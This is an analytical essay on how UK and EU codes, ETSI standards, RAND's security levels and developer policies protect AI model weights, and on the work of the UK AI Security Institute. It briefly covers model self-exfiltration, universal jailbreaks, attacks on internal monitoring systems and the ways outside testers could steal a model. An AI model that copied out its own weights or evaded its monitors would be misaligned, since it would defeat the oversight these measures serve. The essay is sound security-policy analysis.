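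The guide's entry for 5.4.2 has no examples of its own and refers readers to those for 5.4. It lists the risks of poor protection as unauthorised access, theft of intellectual property and exposure of confidential information, which could lead to data breaches and regulatory trouble. These mainly harm the developer and the people whose data it holds. The entry does not mention attacks that a thief could carry out with the model. Elsewhere, the guide classes model theft as a "privacy attack", alongside techniques for extracting personal information from a model.

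Still, the examples for 5.2 and 5.4 are much more specific than the Code. For a language model provider they include:

- encrypting model files in storage, and using encrypted channels to send training data to remote servers
- limiting access by job role and requiring multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
- requiring approval for changes made through automated pipelines
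- logging access to models and sending alerts about unusual or unauthorised attempts to reach the weights
- keeping weights in isolated storage, inside a separate protected area called an enclave.

Encrypting model weights in storage protects them if someone steals a disk or copies a backup. It does less against an intruder on the servers that run the model, because ordinary chips need the weights decrypted to do their calculations. The government's 2026 research programme addresses this problem by proposing hardware that shields data during processing.

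Large outward transfers are one of the clearest signs of weight theft. Sotiropoulos suggests alerts for high-volume downloads in the example for the small open-access developer. The matching example for the language model provider instead refers back to the fraud detection company, which sets up alerts for access to data, weights and configuration files. A careful provider would presumably monitor both access and volume, but would have to combine the examples itself.

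None of these measures is compulsory, because a company can meet the Code's provisions in other ways. The guide does not cover how to verify that a company has met the provisions. Sotiropoulos leaves that to standards bodies and firms that audit and certify security.

### What the Code leaves out

No provision becomes stricter as a model becomes more capable. The closest is 3.1.2, which requires developers to manage the security risks of "superfluous functionalities". The government's example is a model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one. The provision does not require stronger protection for a model that has become good at hacking.

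The Code also does not specify which attackers a developer should be able to keep out. Provision 3.1 requires an analysis of threats and recommends that it cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In the last two, an attacker tries to learn about the training data, for instance whether it included a particular person's medical record. A developer could analyse all three without considering whether a foreign intelligence service could copy its model's weights.

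The Code contains little on insider threats. Least privilege limits what an employee can reach, and the Code requires security training and recommends encouraging staff to report risks. But it has no provision for checking the backgrounds of people who work with weights, or for requiring a second person's approval before anyone copies them. Some respondents to the consultation raised risks linked to employees. The government replied to that set of comments as a whole, saying its earlier risk assessment already covered many of the risks and quite a few others were out of scope.

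These omissions can reasonably be defended because the Code sets a baseline for organisations of every size, and a rule strict enough for a frontier developer could be far too expensive for a charity with a chatbot. Some respondents already considered parts of the draft too burdensome. The government also describes the Code as an addendum to its more general code for software, and a company may vet its staff for reasons unrelated to the Code. But a baseline is enough only if the most capable models get additional protection elsewhere. The government could have kept the baseline and added stricter provisions only for models above a certain level of capability.

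### From the Code to a European standard

ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification within three months. TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the Code's 13 principles and five phases. The European standard EN 304 223 (2025), which has the same title, followed in December after a three-month approval procedure.

| | The Code | TS 104 223 | EN 304 223 |
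|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 January 2025 | April 2025 | Adopted 8 December 2025 |
| Type of document | UK voluntary code | ETSI technical specification | European standard |
| Outside documents | Signposts related guidance | Lists 21 as necessary for applying it | Lists the same 21 as useful background |
| Number of the weights provision | 5.4.2 | 5.2.1-4.2 | 5.2.1-4.2 |
| Standard of protection for weights | "Proportionate" | "Proportionate" | "Proportionate" |

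The weights provision has identical wording in all three documents, but the new numbering can cause confusion. In the European standard, the provision is 5.2.1-4.2, while clause 5.4.2 is about monitoring a system's behaviour.

The scope is also almost the same. All three cover AI systems in general, including generative AI, and exclude academic research on systems that nobody will deploy. ETSI replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers" and added notes relating the Code's roles to those in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. For example, a Developer can be a "provider" under the Act. ETSI also widened the Code's definition of System Operator to include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. ETSI's definition of End-users still contains the UK text's phrase "the voluntary Code".

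The two ETSI documents differ most in how they treat outside references. In April ETSI described 21 of them as "necessary for the application" of the specification, including the NCSC's 2023 guidelines and OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, an early version of its policy for managing risks from its most capable models. In December ETSI moved all 21 to a list of documents that are not required for conformance. This makes the standard easier to apply, because companies no longer have to work out which parts of those documents they must follow. It also means that any stricter rules in them are not requirements of the standard.

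ETSI appears to have introduced an error next to the weights provision. The provision on sensitive data refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause is about the supply chain. The next provision refers them to clause 5.2.2 for open source, but that clause is about infrastructure and does not mention open source. The two references, which appear in both the April and December versions, may have been swapped.

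The European standard is no more demanding about weights than the Code was, although the evidence on AI and hacking changed considerably between January and December 2025. In that time, the NCSC published its second forecast and Anthropic reported a state-sponsored campaign that relied heavily on its model. ETSI's edits suggest that it was formalising an agreed text, not reconsidering how much security each kind of model needs, which helps explain why the wording on weights stayed the same.

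### The guide and the conformance assessment

Two further ETSI documents support the standard. The first is a technical report, TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI published in May 2025. It closely follows Sotiropoulos's guide and uses the same four cases, but leaves out some references to British law, such as a passage on automated decisions under the UK's data protection rules. ETSI wrote the report for the April specification, and the December standard also refers readers to it for examples. The report offers guidance and adds no requirements.

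The second is TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, or checking whether an AI system meets the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to a notice on wired-gov, a website that republishes government announcements. It matters for weights because an assessor has to decide whether a system complies. They can check an inventory by comparing it with the company's systems, but the standard does not specify what "proportionate protections" should be proportionate to. The assessment document could settle this with a specific test or let each company justify its own choice.

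ETSI also plans a report, TR 104 159, that applies the standard to generative AI. When it announced the European standard, ETSI said the report would cover deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Confidentiality could include model weights, but ETSI did not mention them.

The wired-gov notice also said that the UK would soon update the Code to match EN 304 223. The two texts are already so similar that an update limited to matching them would change little and leave the weights provision as it is.

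### Harmonisation and national adoption

Only some European standards are *harmonised* standards, which the European Commission asks a standards body to write in support of a particular law and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If EN 304 223 had this status under the AI Act, companies would have a strong reason to follow it.

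The available evidence suggests that meeting ETSI EN 304 223 does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The standard's foreword does not mention a request from the Commission, and no annex matches its provisions to articles of the Act. The standard cites the Act only as background and in its notes on roles. The Estonian standards body EVS lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard. This evidence is indirect, and a listing in the Official Journal would override it. Without a listing, a company could meet every provision of the standard and still have to show separately that it complies with the Act.

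ETSI set 31 March 2026 as the deadline for announcing the standard nationally. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. These deadlines apply to standards bodies and do not require companies to follow the standard.

At least two countries adopted the standard well before the deadline. Estonia's version became valid on 31 December 2025. Slovenia published its version on 6 January 2026, according to the catalogue entry for iTeh's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). These adoptions make the standard easier for local buyers to cite in contracts, but they are not evidence that any frontier developer has changed how it protects its weights.

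## How strong "proportionate protections" would have to be

The Code requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights without specifying what they should be proportionate to. On a commercial reading, they should be proportionate to what the developer would lose if someone copied the model, including wasted training costs, lost customers and legal trouble. The developer would then buy security until extra protection would cost more than the losses it prevented. On a harm reading, the protections should also reflect the damage that a thief could do to everyone else.

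### Loss to the developer or harm to others

The official guidance mostly fits the commercial reading. The risks that Sotiropoulos lists alongside the weights provision fall mainly on the developer and on people whose data the developer holds. The guide also excludes misuse of AI systems from its scope, although it says measures such as access control and monitoring should reduce misuse as a side effect.

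Some passages support the harm reading. The guide aims to protect "end-users and affected entities", not only developers. It lists the "weaponisation" of a language model among the risks that a disaster recovery plan should cover, and suggests planning for attackers who take over a chatbot to spread misinformation. If a company should plan for harm to outsiders from its own service, it could reasonably consider harm from a stolen copy of its model too.

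The size of the developer may also matter. For a small organisation with an open-access model, Sotiropoulos suggests "a lightweight approach" to checking suppliers. This makes sense if small organisations have less to lose, but a thief can do as much damage with a dangerous model stolen from a small company as with one stolen from a large company.

For most models the two readings differ little, because a thief could do little harm to outsiders with them. They differ most for frontier models, especially if the thief is an intelligence agency that does not compete for the developer's customers. The commercial reading is therefore a reason to keep out criminals, rivals and dishonest employees, and the harm reading is a reason to keep out states as well.

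### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, provides a scale for comparing such protections. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 3 also has all the protections from levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
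|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication; access logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tracking of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Several people's approval for sensitive access; software that makes copying weights difficult; two independent layers of security |
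| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that protects weights during use; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government specialists. It compiled 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees, and used the experts' views to score how feasible each was for each class of attacker. In general, it placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it protects against. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for attackers less capable than states, so a developer that only wants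 to stop criminals doesn't need to defend against them.

Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could follow good industry practice and still lose its weights to one employee with legitimate access.

Stronger attackers require more layers because they are more likely to get through each one. Suppose a criminal gang has a 10% chance of defeating any one layer and a state has a 50% chance. With two independent layers, the gang has a 1% chance of defeating both and the state has a 25% chance. With four layers the state's chance falls to about 6%, and with eight to 0.4%. This works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker who recruits that administrator faces a single layer.

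Limits on outgoing data work because a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, while its written answers are tiny. At one megabyte per second, an intruder could copy out one terabyte in about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it would take more than three years. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others argued that they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

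The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2, but agreed much less about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of requirements for data centres at that level.

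RAND presents its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard, and does not say which level a given model needs. A government or developer still has to decide that, and the two readings of "proportionate" can lead to different answers.

### The EU code and its target attacker

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the UK's wording because it requires developers to name the attackers they are defending against. The code is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not listed.

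The EU code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits those companies to enough security that the "systemic risks" from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. One specified risk is that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks. The code therefore adopts the harm reading, under which protections should be proportionate to the danger to society if the model gets out.

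Under Measure 6.1, each company sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal has to cover non-state outside attackers, insiders and "other expected threat actors". It also has to take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. A company that expects its next model to be much better at hacking should therefore plan stronger security before it finishes training that model.

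An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal. For unreleased weights they include:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to the weights
- a review of who and what may use the weights, at least every six months
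- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but has to justify the change. The background checks have no equivalent in the UK Code. The EU code also requires protection until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it clearly covers retired models.

The EU code leaves the required security level open. Its minimum list of attackers roughly matches RAND's level 3, but "non-state external threats" could mean anyone from a teenager to a major criminal syndicate. The list does not name states, though a company with a very capable model would find it hard to argue that it did not expect state attacks. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

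The main check on these choices is a report that the company must send to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models. In it, the company must state its Security Goal, describe its protections and explain how they meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's report. An official could then object if the company's model can break into hardened networks but the company has planned only for ordinary criminals. That objection is much harder to make under the UK wording, because a developer can call its protections proportionate without naming the attackers they are meant to stop.

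The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so the exemption could apply to a closed model within a year of its release. But the code includes no method for comparing models with different strengths, such as an open-weight model that is better overall but worse at writing browser exploits.

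### What developers say they meet

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published policies that link a model's security to its capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original approach as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards, including protections against weight theft. Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL).

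Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also under ASL-3 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). The standard's security measures aim to prevent theft of model weights. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that the policy's measures against misuse focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so hacking ability was not the main concern.

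Anthropic did not intend ASL-3 to stop theft by states. In an earlier version of its policy, it expected to require a higher standard, able to stop such theft, for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A third-party summary, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic now thinks the higher levels may be impossible for it to reach alone. The summary supports this with RAND's phrase "currently not possible", which it applies to state-level attackers in general. RAND used the phrase about level 5, which is a narrower claim because level 4 should already stop most standard operations by states.

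Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, sets "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the same attackers that the EU code names. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company's previous framework reserved its highest grade, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

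Both companies therefore linked their strongest protection to AI that speeds up AI research, not to AI that breaks into networks. One argument for this is that a thief with an automated research team could train other dangerous models. But a model could then be excellent at hacking without triggering protection against state attackers.

These are commitments, not independent measurements. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated developers' actual levels but noted that no one states them publicly. The speaker also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fall short of RAND's level 2. That may no longer be true at the largest companies, but it shows why outsiders need evidence of developers' practices as well as their policies.

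### The UK wording applied to three developers

The levels in this table are illustrative, because neither the Code nor RAND assigns a level to a particular kind of developer.

| Developer | Commercial reading | Harm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with an adapted customer-service model | SL1 or SL2 | SL1 or SL2 |
| Publisher of open-weight models, before release | SL1 or SL2 | Depends on capability, up to SL4 or SL5 |
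| Publisher of open-weight models, after release | None for the published weights | None for the published weights |
| Laboratory with an unreleased model that can break into hardened networks | About SL3 | SL4, and SL5 if achievable |

Suppose a furniture shop adapts an open-weight model for customer service by training it further on old conversations with customers. A thief could download the original model for free, so stealing the shop's version would not make them better at hacking. The shop would lose the work it put into the adaptation, and its customers could suffer if the thief extracted their addresses or complaints from the model. The two readings lead to much the same protections: encryption, restricted access and alerts for unusual activity. If the shop removed personal details before training, it could justify doing less.

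Neither reading requires an open-weight publisher to keep the weights secret after release. The publisher should still make sure that nobody replaces the download with a sabotaged version. Users can check their copy with a digital fingerprint called a hash.

Before release, the two readings can justify very different levels of security. A company that plans to give its model away next month may lose little from a leak except a well-timed launch, so the commercial reading justifies only modest security. On the harm reading, the company needs to keep the weights safe while it tests whether publication would be dangerous. If someone steals the weights during testing and the tests then show that the model can break into hospital networks, cancelling the release will no longer prevent all misuse. Protection during testing should therefore increase with how dangerous the model might turn out to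 be.

For a laboratory with a dangerous unreleased model, even the commercial reading justifies a lot of security, because the model may have cost hundreds of millions of pounds to train and may be the company's main advantage over its rivals. But that does not necessarily justify the cost of stopping theft by states. The next table uses invented figures, in which a theft would cost the laboratory £1 billion and other people £10 billion. Each total is the yearly cost of security plus the expected loss from theft.

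| Level | Security cost per year | Chance of theft per year | Total, counting only the laboratory's loss | Total, counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | £20m | 20% | £220m | £2,220m |
| SL3 | £60m | 8% | **£140m** | £940m |
| SL4 | £300m | 2% | £320m | **£520m** |

A laboratory that counts only its own loss would choose level 3, while one that counts everyone's would choose level 4. With these figures, level 3 is cheaper on both readings unless the harm to others exceeds £3 billion. The result depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely, but a developer could at least publish its assumptions and let others challenge them.

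An unreleased model is in some ways easier to protect than a released one, because the laboratory does not need to connect it to the internet to serve customers. RAND's level 5 keeps weights on an isolated network except for production use, so an unreleased model's weights would stay there. The main pressure against isolation would come from the laboratory's own researchers, who may want to use their best model every day to write code and run experiments.

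The laboratory also has to consider the model itself as a possible intruder. The EU code counts self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the systems that hold them, as an insider threat. A model that can break into hardened networks might also be able to defeat the controls around it, so the laboratory should test its security against both the model and human attackers.

If a laboratory cannot yet reach level 5, some risk remains under the harm reading that no available protection can remove. The laboratory could limit access to a few people in an isolated facility, delay further training until its security improves, or delete the model. Limiting access clearly counts as a protection, but it is less clear whether a decision not to train a model does. The UK wording may therefore not settle the most important question for such a laboratory.

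Even excellent weight security could leave the methods used to build a model exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to these methods, which an insider may be able to pass on in a short conversation. The UK provision covers training data and weights, but not the methods. A state with plenty of computing power might prefer to steal the methods and train its own model.

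### The secure AI infrastructure programme

The joint programme of DSIT, AISI and the NCSC is looking for ways to make the stronger levels practical. In its January 2026 call for information, the UK government acknowledged that strong protection for weights is especially difficult "without undermining performance and availability". Encryption and checks can slow the constant exchange of data between thousands of chips, and isolation makes it harder to serve customers or fix faults remotely. At level 5, RAND accepts some of this loss and puts security well ahead of availability, a trade-off the government wants to avoid.

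Several of the government's research areas go well beyond the examples in the Code's implementation guide, most of which correspond to RAND's levels 1 and 2. One is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect weights while they are in use, and which RAND places at level 4. The government also wants to make confidential computing more resistant to side-channel attacks, in which an intruder infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. RAND lists advanced protection against these attacks at level 5.

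Another area is cross-domain solutions, which control what passes between a more trusted network and a less trusted one. Such a system might let a model's written answers out but block anything that looks like part of a weight file. The programme may also work on attestation, which is evidence that a machine is running exactly the approved software and weights. Such evidence could reveal tampering and help a developer ensure that only approved machines receive a usable copy of the weights.

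The government asked respondents which threats they considered most significant and where current defences fall short. For each proposed technology, it wanted to know:

- how mature it is and when it could realistically be in use
- what it would cost in money, speed and operational effort
- whether operators could add it to existing data centres or would have to build it in from the start
- where the UK is already strong and where it needs foreign partners
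- what tests or other evidence would show that it works.

The question about existing data centres is urgent because companies are building new ones now. RAND warned that level 4 may require changes to how data centres are set up, and that some of the most demanding work could take years. If a company starts this work only once it has a dangerous model, it may have to keep that model in a building designed for lower security.

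The call closed on 28 February 2026. The government limited responses to five pages plus annexes and told respondents to leave out classified information and sensitive security details. Leaving these out was sensible for documents sent by email, but it made the call better suited to collecting ideas than to finding out how well developers protect their weights.

The government said it would use responses to the call to refine the programme's research priorities and plan technical pilots in a controlled environment, and that it might publish a short summary. techUK's *Government seeks views on opportunities and challenges in secure AI infrastructure* (2026) adds that the call aimed to inform future policy. The call offered no funding and was not a procurement exercise.

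The pilots could help to define "proportionate" by measuring the burden of strong protection. If hardware that protects weights during use slowed a large group of AI chips by 2%, a laboratory with a dangerous model would struggle to call it disproportionate. The laboratory would have a much better case if the hardware slowed the chips by half, at least on the commercial reading of "proportionate".

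## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

AISI, one of the three partners in the secure AI infrastructure programme, became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. When the government chose the new name, ministers were mainly concerned with people who use AI to harm others, more than with how developers guard their models.

### The announcement of February 2025

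Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team would study, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the NCSC and the rest of the national security community.

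Ministers dropped two subjects, saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias here means unfair treatment of some groups, as when a recruitment tool marks down women. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling such matters elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

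The institute's remit still included loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee or stop an AI system. Kyle called it potentially catastrophic in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

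### Three meanings of "security"

The word can refer to three kinds of work, and the government's documents do not give them equal attention.

| Meaning | Example | Founding paper, 2023 | Announcement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public from attacks that use AI | Testing whether a model can break into a network | Included | The main subject |
| Making models resist misuse | Finding ways around a model's refusals so that the developer can fix them | Included | Brief mention in Kyle's speech |
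| Protecting the models themselves | Checking who can copy the weights | Included in general terms | Not mentioned |

On the second meaning, Kyle said that existing safeguards were insufficient and that people could get around them in every model the institute had tested. On the third, there is no mention of model weights or their theft in the press release, the speech or the letter. Kyle said the NCSC's expertise would help in understanding how attackers might use AI, although its involvement could also have been a reason to discuss weight theft.

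The 2023 founding paper was broader. In it, the UK government wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope" and that the institute would examine "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures" in AI systems. It also named insecure model weights as one way for determined people to misuse a model. Although ministers said they had removed the work on bias, they never said this about the security work. They left it out when they explained what the new name meant.

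### The case for the new name and the case against

Kyle argued that most people would expect such an institute to study the gravest risks, and that its scientists should not be deciding what counts as discrimination. He said the harms were already happening, citing criminals who used live deepfakes on a video call to steal $25 million. He also linked security to growth, arguing that businesses will only use AI they trust.

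At the same time, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. By their account, the new name mostly described what the institute was already doing.

Critics thought the change was real and a mistake. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, accepted that national security is "an essential duty of any government", but objected that a narrower institute could leave harms to people and society unaddressed after the government had promised to tackle them, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak made that promise as prime minister in 2023, when he said the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation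 to the most extreme. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether anyone else would take on the abandoned work. Kyle's letter is only a partial answer. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, but Kyle did not say that it or any other scheme would test frontier models for bias. The founding paper had listed such tests among the institute's likely early evaluations.

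In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, warned that superficial checks made "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be insulated from partnerships with industry. She had some grounds for concern, because the government announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in the same press release.

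One critic would have preferred less attention to risk. This was Bhatti, whose *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help organisations use AI.

### What the institute worked on afterwards

AISI's blog is an incomplete record of its work from February 2024 to October 2026, but it supports Hogarth's claim that security was the priority from the start. No title or summary on it mentions bias, before or after the renaming, and the first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards. Birtwistle was right that the institute had lost part of its remit, though it seems to have published little on that part before losing it.

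The institute also kept studying some effects on society that have little to do with crime. After the renaming, AISI published research on how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and why they tend to agree with their users. In February 2026 it reported a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. It carried out the study with a government unit on the future of work.

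Research on loss of control continued too. techUK (2025) listed AI alignment and control among the three priorities in the research agenda of May 2025, and by February 2026 AISI's Alignment Project had funded 60 research projects. But AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in his review of 2025 that the institute had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's assurance that the work would not change.

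Cyber tests became much more prominent in 2026, when models began to complete AISI's simulated attacks. The new name may have encouraged this, but any institute that studied dangerous capabilities would probably have paid more attention to cyber tests as models improved. AISI followed Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere, and it and its American counterpart jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI also published the findings, though Kyle had said not long before that the results had to stay private.

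### Making models harder to misuse

The institute's closest work with developers concerns the second meaning of security. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers look for ways around a model's safeguards, and the company uses what they find to strengthen them. Both companies gave the testers deep access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. "Model security" in the title therefore refers to resisting misuse, not to an inspection of the servers that hold the weights.

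The same month, AISI and the NCSC considered how far ordinary cyber security practice could help. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser can usually report it privately to the maker, who fixes it and may pay a reward. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces joint guidance on handling safeguard bypasses in a similar way. Professional Security reported that the guidance draws on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and on AISI's experience judging a public contest to break AI agents' safeguards.

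According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the guidance recommends that a developer:

- define clearly what counts as a successful bypass
- review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders
- make reports easy to track and reproduce.

The NCSC and AISI warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having such a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open who should be told about a bypass and who should coordinate the response, since a bypass may work on several companies' models, while a flaw in one browser usually belongs to one company. It is also hard to judge how serious a bypass is without knowing where customers have deployed the model.

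AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on studies of more than 30 systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found that every system had "universal jailbreaks", which are bypasses that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. But the best-defended models had become harder to bypass for some kinds of request. These findings support the government's claim that the institute does useful security work, since developers learn where their safeguards fail. They do not show how much of the improvement the companies would have made without AISI.

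Most safeguards are little help once someone has stolen the weights. Removing dangerous material from the training data may be an exception, because the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it. Removing material about hacking would have a drawback, because much of the knowledge that helps attackers also helps defenders.

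### What the institute can and cannot do

AISI can test a model, tell the developer what it found and suggest changes. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator, will not certify any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. Kyle maintained this position in Munich, where he promised companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

The institute also does not set the threshold for unacceptable danger in every field. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that four other ministries manage the risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including the thresholds for harm. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would pass the evidence to the officials responsible but could not order the developer to hold the model back.

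Access depends on agreement, so it can change quickly. In May 2026 a minister praised AISI as one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). Four months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. By mid-November AISI was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, so OpenAI, at least, had not permanently ended the institute's access.

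Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that an institute built around early access is vulnerable to such decisions. This dependence also supports Khlaaf's concern about independence to some extent, because a tester that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and it has published several that were uncomfortable for developers. But outsiders would find it difficult to tell because, as Narayan put it, the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models the institute tests.

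### Has it reviewed how developers guard their weights?

AISI has not published such a review on its blog, although its founding paper allowed for one. The closest work is a project from July 2026, in which a team attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. This work could help a company catch a model that tries to copy its own weights out. It would be much less useful for judging whether a foreign intelligence service could break in or an engineer could take a copy.

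The institute may have done more in private, since publishing a detailed review of a company's defences would show thieves its weak points. But in January 2026 the UK government was still asking industry how it assesses "the risks to the confidentiality and integrity of model weights". Officials may have already inspected several developers and wanted to hear from the rest of the industry, but it is at least as likely that they did not have a full picture.

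Reviewing weight security would also require a different kind of access from testing a model's safeguards, for which researchers mainly need an account and some information about how the safeguards work. Reviewers would need to know where every copy of the weights is, who can reach it and what the company's logs would record if someone moved it. They would probably also want to attempt a break-in. AISI could draw on the NCSC for these skills, but it would still need the developer's consent.

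AISI has since offered, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to help industry work out how to develop the most capable systems securely. The offer followed a commitment by the Prime Minister in September. AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

### The risks of letting testers in

More outside testing also creates more ways to attack a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined these risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. Their study, which Google supported, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. A government tester with the same access would still face many of the same problems.

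Hurel and colleagues concluded that every type of access carries some risk. They rated each type against several threats, including model theft, in which they include distillation as well as copying the weights.

| What the tester can do | Risk of model theft | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Medium | Distillation through systematic questions |
| Read the model's internals | High | Direct copying of the weights |
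| Change the model's internals | Medium | Copying weights after removing the safety training |
| Reach the computers that run the model | Medium | Inferring secrets from signals that the hardware gives off |

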